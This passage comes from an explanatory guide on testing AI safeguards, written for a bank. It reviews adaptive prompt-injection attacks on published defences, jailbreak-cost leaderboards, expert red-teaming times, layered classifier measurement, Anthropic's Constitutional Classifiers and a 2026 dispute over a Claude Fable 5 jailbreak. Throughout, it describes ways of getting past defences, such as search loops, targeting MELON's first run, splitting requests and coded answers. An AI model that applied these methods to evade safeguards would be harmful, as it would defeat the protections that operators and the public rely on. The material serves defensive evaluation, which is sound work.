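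Failed attacks can give a misleading impression of a model's security. Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini with the stock attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in an agent's data, and it never succeeded, even with no added defence. But an automated search that repeatedly revised its injections succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, and in about half of those it needed no more than 58 tries.

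### Why a test should adapt to the defence

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence deserves trust only if testers have adapted their attacks to that particular defence. Some steps in their argument are stronger than others.

Attackers can change what they send. A customer who gets a refusal can reword the request, and a fraudster whose invoice fails can send another. However, the attackers' logs that Cisco Talos studied suggest that many attackers don't have to revise much.

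A defence can block a fixed list of attacks without being able to block anything else. Developers often build a defence using published attacks and then test it on similar ones, so a good result may show only that the defence blocks attacks like those it was built on. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's stock attacks, and Nasr and colleagues' search raised that to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks, failed on every goal they tried. The same problem had already appeared in research on image classifiers, where variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences.

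The argument also needs a standard for what counts as secure. In computer security, a defence is robust if the strongest attackers can't reliably get past it, even when they know how it works. Nasr and colleagues trace this idea to an 1883 work on military ciphers by Auguste Kerckhoffs. The standard is a choice rather than a finding, and a bank could reasonably reject it for some purposes. If the bank only wants to stop customers from making its assistant swear, it doesn't need to know how the assistant would hold up against a well-funded expert.

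But a bank that accepts the standard has to let its testers study the defence and target it, as the strongest attacker would. For example, a defence called MELON runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless task of summarising the same material. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the material probably contains an instruction. A search for attacks that used no knowledge of this method succeeded 76% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B. When the attacker had full knowledge of how MELON works, it found injections that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

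Testers can also wrongly conclude that a defence holds if they stop too early. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret after reading untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues trained a language model to attack it, and at first every attempt failed. Partway through training, the attacking model found a few prompts that partly worked, refined them quickly, and eventually bypassed the defence in every case.

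A failed attack doesn't prove that a defence is sound, even if the attack was long and well informed. An evaluation can at most, in Nasr and colleagues' words, "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some add wording to the prompt, some retrain the model, some are separate detectors, and some, like MELON, rely on a hidden check. The researchers drew on four families of attack:

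- Gradient methods use a model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to a prompt would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for prompts that come closer to the goal.
- Search keeps a pool of earlier attempts and has a language model rewrite the promising ones.
- Human attackers read the system's responses and think of something else to try.

All four attack methods repeat the same cycle of proposing attacks, scoring them, keeping the best and revising them. For each defence, the researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to work, so the study doesn't rank attacks or defences. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

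The results for injection detectors matter most to the bank. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the search succeeded in 90% or more of the scenarios against three of the four detectors, and in 71% against PIGuard. The table also shows how many of the benchmark's ordinary tasks the agent completed with each detector. (The attack figures for Protect AI leave out goals that its redactions made impossible.)

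| Detector | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Stock attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

Prompt Guard hardly affected the agent's work or the attacker's. PIGuard stopped the stock attack completely and resisted the search best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would stay resistant if tuned to an acceptable false positive rate. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of detector, since GPT-5 Mini with no detector resisted the search nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard.

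The scenarios involved office work, workplace chat and travel. The researchers left out AgentDojo's banking tasks because they considered them less realistic uses of agents today, so a bank whose assistant pays invoices would have to test that use itself.

#### People compared with automated search

More than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes. They wrote injections for 40 challenges, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

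People and the search both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares a crowd with a single run of the search, so it doesn't show that a typical person does better. The search might well have succeeded more often with several fresh starts. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The search relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and a newer model might close the gap.

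Most individual submissions failed, so the average is a poor guide to whether a system can resist attack. For GPT-5 behind Protect AI's detector, the success rate per submission rounds to 0.0%, but Nasr and colleagues report that competitors beat every challenge, so a few successes must have been lost in the rounding. In one of the Prompt Guard challenges, the rate was higher with the detector (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). This probably reflects differences in who attacked and how hard they tried, rather than the detector making the model easier to fool.

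#### Whether real attackers could do this

A bank might object that its attackers have less access and less money than the attacker in the tests. After every try, the search received the detector's confidence score and its verdict, whereas a fraudster who emails an invoice to a stranger gets no score and may never find out what the assistant did with it. The researchers also assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to learn whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break.

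The access is easier to get than it sounds, though, because Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector can all be downloaded. A fraudster who guesses which one the bank uses can run a copy at home and revise the invoice until the score is low. They could also open an account and upload invoices to the assistant as a customer. The human competitors received no detector scores, but they watched the agent work, which a fraudster usually couldn't do.

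The search also didn't need a huge number of tries. It allowed up to 800 per scenario, but when it beat one of the four detectors, the median was between 21 and 93, depending on the detector and the model. Someone could do that by hand in a few evenings. The objection is stronger when the attacker has to make every try on the bank's own system, because dozens of suspicious invoices from one account would show up in the logs and the bank could close the account.

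Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors are easy to deploy and can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Such attacks are probably common, so stopping them is a real benefit, and a test with a fixed list of attacks can measure it.

Some attacks fail because of how a system works, whatever the attacker tries. CaMeL finishes writing its program before any untrusted text arrives, so the attack could not have succeeded in most of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, and they didn't run their search against it. Five of the researchers had helped design CaMeL, but the reasoning doesn't depend on trusting them. The bank could rely on a failure like this more than on any number of failed attempts, as long as the software does what its designers intended. The bank would still have to test for attacks that don't need to add a step to the program.

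### The AI Security Leaderboard

If a determined enough attacker can break nearly every defence, testing whether a model can be broken won't help the bank choose between two models. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, instead estimated what it costs to break each model. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* reports July 2026 tests of four leading models using 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

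The testers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. Of these, 23 are ways of presenting the request, such as a document with a gap for the model to fill in, and 21 are additions, such as a persona. Another 17 transform the text, for instance by encoding it, and 6 are scripted follow-up messages. The 67 building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways.

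A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand. FAR.AI first tested each combination on eight goals in a domain and kept those that succeeded on at least half. It tested these on 24 different goals, again keeping those that succeeded on at least half, and then tested the remaining combinations on all 72. FAR.AI called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 goals in at least one domain.

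| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

FAR.AI got the $58 and $278 averages by dividing the cost of the search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It also made a more careful estimate for an attacker who needs only one. This estimate assumes the attacker screens combinations cheaply and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred requests, and it gives less credit for near-copies of the same idea. It put the cost of a universal jailbreak at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Changing the assumptions changed the costs but not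 how the models ranked by cost.

These prices don't cover biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. That overstates the technical results, which counted a jailbreak if it worked in just one domain and included none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

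#### What the zeros leave out

FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks, which query a model repeatedly and revise the prompt based on its responses, because running them against every goal would have cost too much. But FAR.AI acknowledges that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore come from a test that left out the attacks most likely to break them.

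A zero also doesn't mean that the model refused every request. A combination that succeeded on 70% of the cyberattack goals would have missed the threshold, but an attacker might still find it useful and could try to improve it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers built an automated system that turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one.

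The automated judges made the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. In a check against human labels, they missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those rates held in the final round, a combination would have had to work on about 98% of the goals to score 75%. FAR.AI accepts that it probably undercounted jailbreaks, but reasonably argues that the undercount doesn't explain the large differences between models.

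FAR.AI warns in its launch post that a result like this is "not a certificate of safety". The result does show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist a broad set of attacks that take few resources and work on the other two models. That is useful to a bank choosing among the four.

### The rule of three

Some simple arithmetic shows how much 1,000 failures can rule out. Suppose a share p of all the combinations would work as universal jailbreaks, and a tester draws n of them at random. The chance that none of them works is:

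(1 − p)^n

To find the largest p that fits comfortably with seeing no successes, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 1,000 randomly drawn combinations all fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the success rate, with 95% confidence. This means that if more than 0.3% of the combinations worked, a tester would see 1,000 failures in a row less than 5% of the time.

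With 100 million possible combinations, a limit of 0.3% still allows for as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks. If the true share were 0.1%, or 100,000 jailbreaks, a test of 1,000 combinations would miss them all about 37% of the time.

The limit also applies only to the collection the tester sampled from. In FAR.AI's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 1.8% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of those the expert chose from the same building blocks. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the expert's 500 failures are further evidence of robustness, but they don't establish a limit of 0.6% under the rule of three, because the expert didn't choose the combinations at random. The rule also gives no limit for attacks that use a building block beyond the existing 67 that nobody has thought of yet.

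FAR.AI used the same rule to get its figure of more than $14,200. Where it found no universal jailbreak, it assumed the highest rate the rule allows and calculated what a search would cost at that rate. The same figure appears in every domain for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and in biology for the other two models, so it mostly reflects the size of the test and can't show which of the two stronger models is harder to break.

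FAR.AI describes $14,200 as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence. That is too strong, because the formula estimates average spending, and some attackers would get lucky and spend less. If 0.3% of combinations worked, someone trying them at random would have about a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100. An attacker who chose combinations as skilfully as FAR.AI's expert did, or who adapted them, might spend far less than the average.

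The bank can make better use of the rule with its customers' harmless messages, because it can sample them from the population it cares about. If the validator flags none of 1,000 harmless messages chosen at random from last month's traffic, its false positive rate on that month's harmless messages is probably below 0.3%.

### How long experts take

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its experts can adapt, so these tests cover much of what FAR.AI left out. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model with a publicly known attack. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

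Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Davies attributes such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards, and the institute found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its robustness. So the bank shouldn't assume that a more capable model is harder to jailbreak, or that a model that resists questions about viruses will also resist questions about payslips.

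Davies calls the time taken to find a jailbreak a "pretty rough metric", and a single timing gives only a rough estimate of the average. If a jailbreak were a random event, equally likely to be found at every moment, one seven-hour search would be consistent with an average of anything from about two hours to more than eleven days. Experts don't search at random, so the real uncertainty may be smaller, but another team with different habits could easily have taken an hour or a week. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

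The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested, including some on which FAR.AI found none. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. FAR.AI later tried its 1,500 combinations on GPT-5.5 without finding a universal jailbreak in any domain. Their results differed in the same way on GPT-5.6. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's own account, says the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours.

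These results are compatible because OpenAI changed its safeguards between the two sets of tests. The company made several updates after the institute's attack on GPT-5.5, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked. OpenAI also says it fixed the specific attacks reported on GPT-5.6. The institute's successes therefore don't prove that either model still had a universal jailbreak when FAR.AI tested it.

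They do make it hard to conclude from FAR.AI's zeros that there was nothing to find. The institute expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to find similar methods, and its record supports this. When a new model comes out and a fixed set of attacks fails, the bank should assume that a determined expert could still break it, and ask how long that would take.

### Forecasting rare failures

A large sample that resembles future traffic can forecast how often rare failures will occur in ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model write a new final answer to each. It then used automated labelling to count the answers that broke its policies. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate the harassment policy.

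To check the method, OpenAI used it to simulate GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2. With an error of that size, a forecast of 10 violations in 100,000 turns would mean a real rate of roughly 8 to 12. Errors were larger for the rarest violations, mostly because of random noise. OpenAI also warns that its automated labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour and that traffic changes over time.

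This approach still needs a lot of data. If 8.6 turns in 100,000 are violations, a sample of 1,000 turns would contain no violations about 92% of the time. The bank would have to examine more than 100,000 turns to expect ten violations. It can't learn such a rate from a smaller test unless it can assume some relationship between the failures it sees and the ones it doesn't.

FAR.AI's results offer limited support for such a relationship. On Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, random combinations mostly did best in the same domains as the expert's, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairs of model and domain. A random test could therefore have predicted where an expert would find the weakest safeguards. It would have been a poor guide to the share of the expert's combinations that would work, which was about 12 times the random share for Grok 4.5 and 26 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ratios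 like these also can't be used to estimate an expert's success rate on a model where the random test had no successes.

Forecasting jailbreaks is also harder because attackers search for the rare prompt that works. OpenAI's forecasts cover ordinary conversations. To look for universal jailbreaks, the company ran automated attacks on GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip, or about 80 years on one chip. It plans to keep running them while the model is in use.

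## Testing a model and its classifiers as one system

A tester asks the bank's assistant how to forge a payslip and gets a short apology. The validator may have blocked the request, the model may have refused it, or the model may have written full instructions that the output check then discarded. If the bank shows the same apology in all three cases, the tester can't tell which happened.

The bank needs to know which part stopped the attacks, because it will change the parts separately. If the validator stopped every attack and the bank later raises the validator's threshold to annoy fewer customers, the model may answer many of the attacks that now get through. If only the model refused them, the protection could disappear when the bank switches to a cheaper model.

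The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes how members of the forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, test safeguards both individually and together. Individual tests locate a safeguard's weaknesses more precisely, while combined tests can reveal faults that appear only when components that work correctly alone interact.

### Counting at each stage

With a log of what happened to each attack, the bank can calculate three shares:

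- v = attacks the validator passes ÷ all attacks
- m = forbidden answers the model writes ÷ attacks the validator passed
- c = forbidden answers the output check catches ÷ forbidden answers the model wrote

attack success rate = v × m × (1 − c)

For example, the validator might pass 200 of 1,000 attacks, the model might give a forbidden answer to 30 of those, and the output check might catch 24 of the 30. Six of the 1,000 attacks then succeed, which matches the formula: 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

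The formula is exact because each share counts only what the previous stage let through. The result can be badly wrong if the bank takes the shares from separate tests. Suppose a filter misses 5% of attacks in its vendor's test, and 10% of attacks succeed against a model with no filter in someone else's. Multiplying the two gives 0.5%, which is right only if the failures are independent.

Of 1,000 attacks, the filter misses 50, and 100 would succeed against the model alone. If the failures are independent, a tenth of the 50 missed attacks succeed, which is five attacks, or 0.5% of the total. If all 50 are among the 100 that beat the model, all 50 succeed, or 5%. If there is no overlap, none succeed. Given only the two published rates, the combined success rate could be anything from 0% to 5%.

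To measure the overlap, the bank has to send every attack to the model, including those the validator would have blocked. It can do this on a test copy of the assistant, but not on the live service, where the model never receives a blocked message.

### Failures that coincide

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how many attacks passed various filters and how many succeeded. The model behind the filters was Llama 3 8B, which is small and fairly old. The fourth column below multiplies the second and third to give the success rate we would expect if the filter and the model failed independently.

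| Attack and filter | Success with no filter | Passed by the filter | Success if independent | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request split into pieces, Llama Guard | 10% | 84% | 8.4% | 10% |
| Request split into pieces, WildGuard | 10% | 50% | 5% | 8% |
| Automated role-play, Llama Guard | 2% | 47% | 0.9% | 2% |
| Optimised string, WildGuard | 13% | 2% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Optimised string, Prompt Guard | 13% | 8% | 1% | 0% |

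Llama Guard blocked 16% of the split requests without reducing the success rate, because the model would have refused all of the blocked requests anyway. WildGuard blocked 98% of the optimised strings, but every string it missed also succeeded against the model. It probably missed only a couple, so I wouldn't conclude much from that row alone.

 The last row shows the opposite pattern, in which the model refused everything that Prompt Guard let through.

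The filter and the model probably fail together when a disguise removes the signs that both react to. For example, splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces leaves little for either to recognise. A disguise can also be so heavy that the filter misses the request but the model can't understand it well enough to comply.

### GuardrailAgent

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measures each stage of a defence with two screening agents, both driven by GPT-4.1 mini. The input agent compares a message with a store of known jailbreak prompts, then with summaries of attack strategies from research papers. The output agent compares the model's answer with stored answers from earlier jailbreaks.

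The input agent flagged 93.1% of more than 1,400 attack prompts aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, a small model with weak safeguards of its own, and the two agents together flagged 93.9%. Many of those prompts would have failed even without the agents, so the researchers measured the stages again on only the prompts that got an unsafe answer from the model.

| Defence | Missed at input | Caught at output, of those missed | Caught overall |
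|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |

GuardrailAgent let through 11.5% of the working jailbreaks, nearly twice the 6.1% it missed in the full set. A bank that relied on the 6.1% figure would underestimate its risk, because many of the easiest attacks to detect posed no threat.

The output agent was tested only on attacks that the input agent had missed, so its 15.9% isn't directly comparable with the 47.3% caught by AutoDefense, a defence that checks only outputs and examined the answers to all the working jailbreaks. If an output check with AutoDefense's catch rate failed independently of GuardrailAgent's input agent, only about 7.2% of the jailbreaks would get past both (0.137 × 0.527).

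GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, 100 of which were innocent role-play, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 and 2.2% for OpenAI Moderation. At 1.6%, the bank would wrongly flag about 16,000 of its 999,000 harmless messages. The agents are also slow, taking 6.8 seconds on the input and 3.6 on the output. Running both costs about $0.009 per message, or around $9,000 for the bank to screen a million.

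### Constitutional Classifiers

In 2025 Anthropic tested a much more heavily defended system. Its Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. For example, explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, but explaining how to acquire restricted chemicals is not.

A language model without refusal training writes questions and answers for each category. Software then translates and paraphrases them and combines them with known jailbreak techniques, and engineers train two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's message. The other rescores the answer after every token and cuts it off if the score crosses a threshold, so the user can start reading before the check has finished.

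#### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by prototype classifiers, and estimates that 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. It offered up to $15,000 per report for a single technique that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports described a technique that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

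The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic had deliberately favoured robustness over usefulness, but a bank could not run an assistant that refused so many customers. The 3,000 hours of testing are therefore evidence that classifiers can stop skilled attackers, but not that they can do so with a refusal rate customers would accept.

Testing the whole service exposed a fault that testing the classifiers alone would have missed. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful content, but a mistake in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

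The automated grader was another weak point. The most successful red-teamers often reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got very long answers that scored well because of their length. Anthropic thinks many of these high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

#### Success with and without the classifiers

Anthropic then built a version with smaller classifiers, more examples of harmless content and new thresholds. In an automated test on chemical weapons, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

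For the prototype, Anthropic also added the defences one at a time and reran a sample of the red-teamers' prompts:

| Defences in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training may matter more than it appears to here, because the attackers wrote these prompts for a model that already had it and had presumably dropped ideas that it stopped. Anthropic thinks the 16% is low for a model with no defences because red-teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. The credit each layer gets also depends on the order in which the testers add the layers. If they had added the output classifier first, the input classifier might have had much less left to stop.

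In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude to the public for a week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats. Four teams earned bounties, and one passed all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak. Earlier red-teamers had not found a universal jailbreak.

### The 2026 successor

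Separate input and output classifiers left a gap because neither checked the question and answer together. Anthropic explained in January 2026 that attackers could scatter a request through harmless material, so that the input classifier had no complete request to recognise. They could also get the model to answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier did not have.

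Such tricks can make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one trick and 49% with another. This did little to reassure Anthropic, since the difference between the two suggests that someone could find a version that lowers the model's performance less.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It caught more attacks but took 50% more computing to run, so Anthropic added a lighter classifier in front and sent only suspicious exchanges to the heavier one. A false alarm at the first stage then uses some extra computing instead of causing a refusal. In the final design, the first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activity as the model writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and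 the system combines the two scores.

The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability here is a technique that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| Design | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost of classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
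| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final design. They needed 30 hours to find its one high-risk vulnerability, and nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in half the normal detail.

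Some of the headline improvements depend on the baseline. Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its newer version of the two-classifier design had a rate of only 0.073%. The saving in compute is fortyfold relative to the exchange classifier and a smaller but still large 29-fold or so relative to the earlier design, which used less compute.

The evidence that the final design is more robust is also weaker than the number of attempts suggests. At the oldest design's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The questions and bounties changed between tests as well. The final design is probably harder to break, but one vulnerability more or less would noticeably change the comparison.

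The bounty programme also missed some jailbreaks. Its participants found no technique that got the two-stage design to answer all the questions in detail, but experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The most useful result for the bank may be that combining a probe with the larger of two language-model classifiers stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, although the probe takes almost no compute to run. Anthropic compared how the three scored about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming. The two language-model classifiers tended to rank the exchanges alike, while the probe and the larger classifier agreed less. A bank that wants a second screen should therefore look for one that works differently from the first, and check on real attacks that it misses different ones.

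### Turning attacks into training data

Developers can use a successful jailbreak to improve the validator. They confirm that the answer was harmful, write variants of the prompt in other words and on other subjects, and add these variants to the validator's training examples. They also need harmless messages that resemble the attack, to prevent over-defence, where the validator blocks harmless prompts. After retraining, they have to set the threshold and measure the false positives again.

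Anthropic automated much of this for its 2025 classifiers by giving a language model descriptions of known jailbreaks and having it write new attacks. GuardrailAgent uses a simpler loop, adding a prompt to its store of known jailbreaks when the input agent misses an attack and the output agent catches it. Starting with an empty store, the system raised its input detection rate from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts.

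That improvement came mostly from attacks that reuse a template, because once the store contains one example, the next is easy to match. Chang and colleagues found much weaker results for TAP and PAIR, which automatically keep rewriting a prompt, because each rewrite can differ a lot from the last. The defense also can't learn from attacks that both agents miss. These made up 84% of the working jailbreaks in the earlier table that the input agent had let through.

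A validator can become very good at recognising known attacks and still miss others. Prompt Guard blocked every handwritten jailbreak in the *SelfGrader* tests but let through 94% of the split requests and all of the prompts in a multilingual set. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it had fitted its training data too closely.

Testers can look for this by holding back whole techniques from training instead of individual prompts. Anthropic's 86% and 5% come from attacks that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data. For its 2026 comparison of probes and classifiers, the company used only exchanges from red-teamers whose work was never used in training. Both tests, like Fomin's held-out datasets, are better than a random split, but they can't replace an adaptive attack.

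### Claude Fable 5 and the export controls

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of the world's most capable models, went offline because of a disagreement over a single jailbreak. Anthropic had released them on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence.

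Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found the technique for getting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about the finding, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

On June 12 the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

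#### The two positions

Officials saw Amazon's findings as proof of a national security problem. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, supported the order and called the issue serious but easy to fix.

Anthropic objected that one narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that applying that standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Bracy doesn't report any government demand that Anthropic block every jailbreak, but Anthropic objected as if the order implied something close to that. The company thinks making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

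Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government in an open letter to lift the controls. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding software flaws, and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They also asked for an open, scientific process for judging such risks. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called for independent testing rather than reliance on companies' blog posts.

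The two sides mostly agreed about what had happened but differed on what could be concluded from a single success. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests that this bypass added little danger, but it covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Officials' concern was reasonable, because on June 12 they had a confirmed failure in a three-day-old model and no agreed way to tell whether the same technique would lead to something worse. The order is harder to justify, because it also cut off defenders before anyone had worked out how serious the failure was.

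#### The fix

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked closely with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5. Fable 5 came back on July 1, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the situation a fragile truce.

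Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as one filter for one technique. The 99% is therefore a detection rate for a known attack and doesn't measure how the system would handle a different one. FAR.AI's July test gives broader evidence of Fable 5's robustness, though it left out adaptive attacks.

### The safety margin and its price

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already accepted many such errors when it launched Fable 5. It deliberately sets its cyber classifiers to block some probably harmless requests, letting through only those that look clearly safe. It calls this buffer the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

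Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses that can serve attackers or defenders, such as developing exploits. They should allow ordinary work such as debugging. The fourth group is low-risk work that mostly helps defenders, including finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic would like to allow this work but blocks a large share of it as part of the safety margin.

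A hired security tester and a criminal can send the same request, so Anthropic plans to block high-risk work on Fable 5, even for legitimate testers, until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

A blocked request to Fable 5 goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and the user gets a notice. A developer with a harmless request may therefore still get an answer, though from a less capable model, so each false positive harms users less than an outright refusal would. Anthropic doesn't give the false positive rate, so outsiders can't work out the total harm.

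A wide margin also affects how testers should count jailbreaks. If a technique gets the model to do something the classifiers normally block, it has bypassed them, but the result may be harmless work inside the margin. Anthropic says the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 by the end of June were of this kind. Testers who counted every bypass as a success would make a cautious system look worse than one that never tried to block such requests. The bank should judge success by its list of forbidden results and record bypasses of the validator separately.

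The margin also doesn't protect a bank against fraud and scams without a cyber element, which could include a forged payslip. These are outside these classifiers' scope, though other safeguards may cover them.

### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

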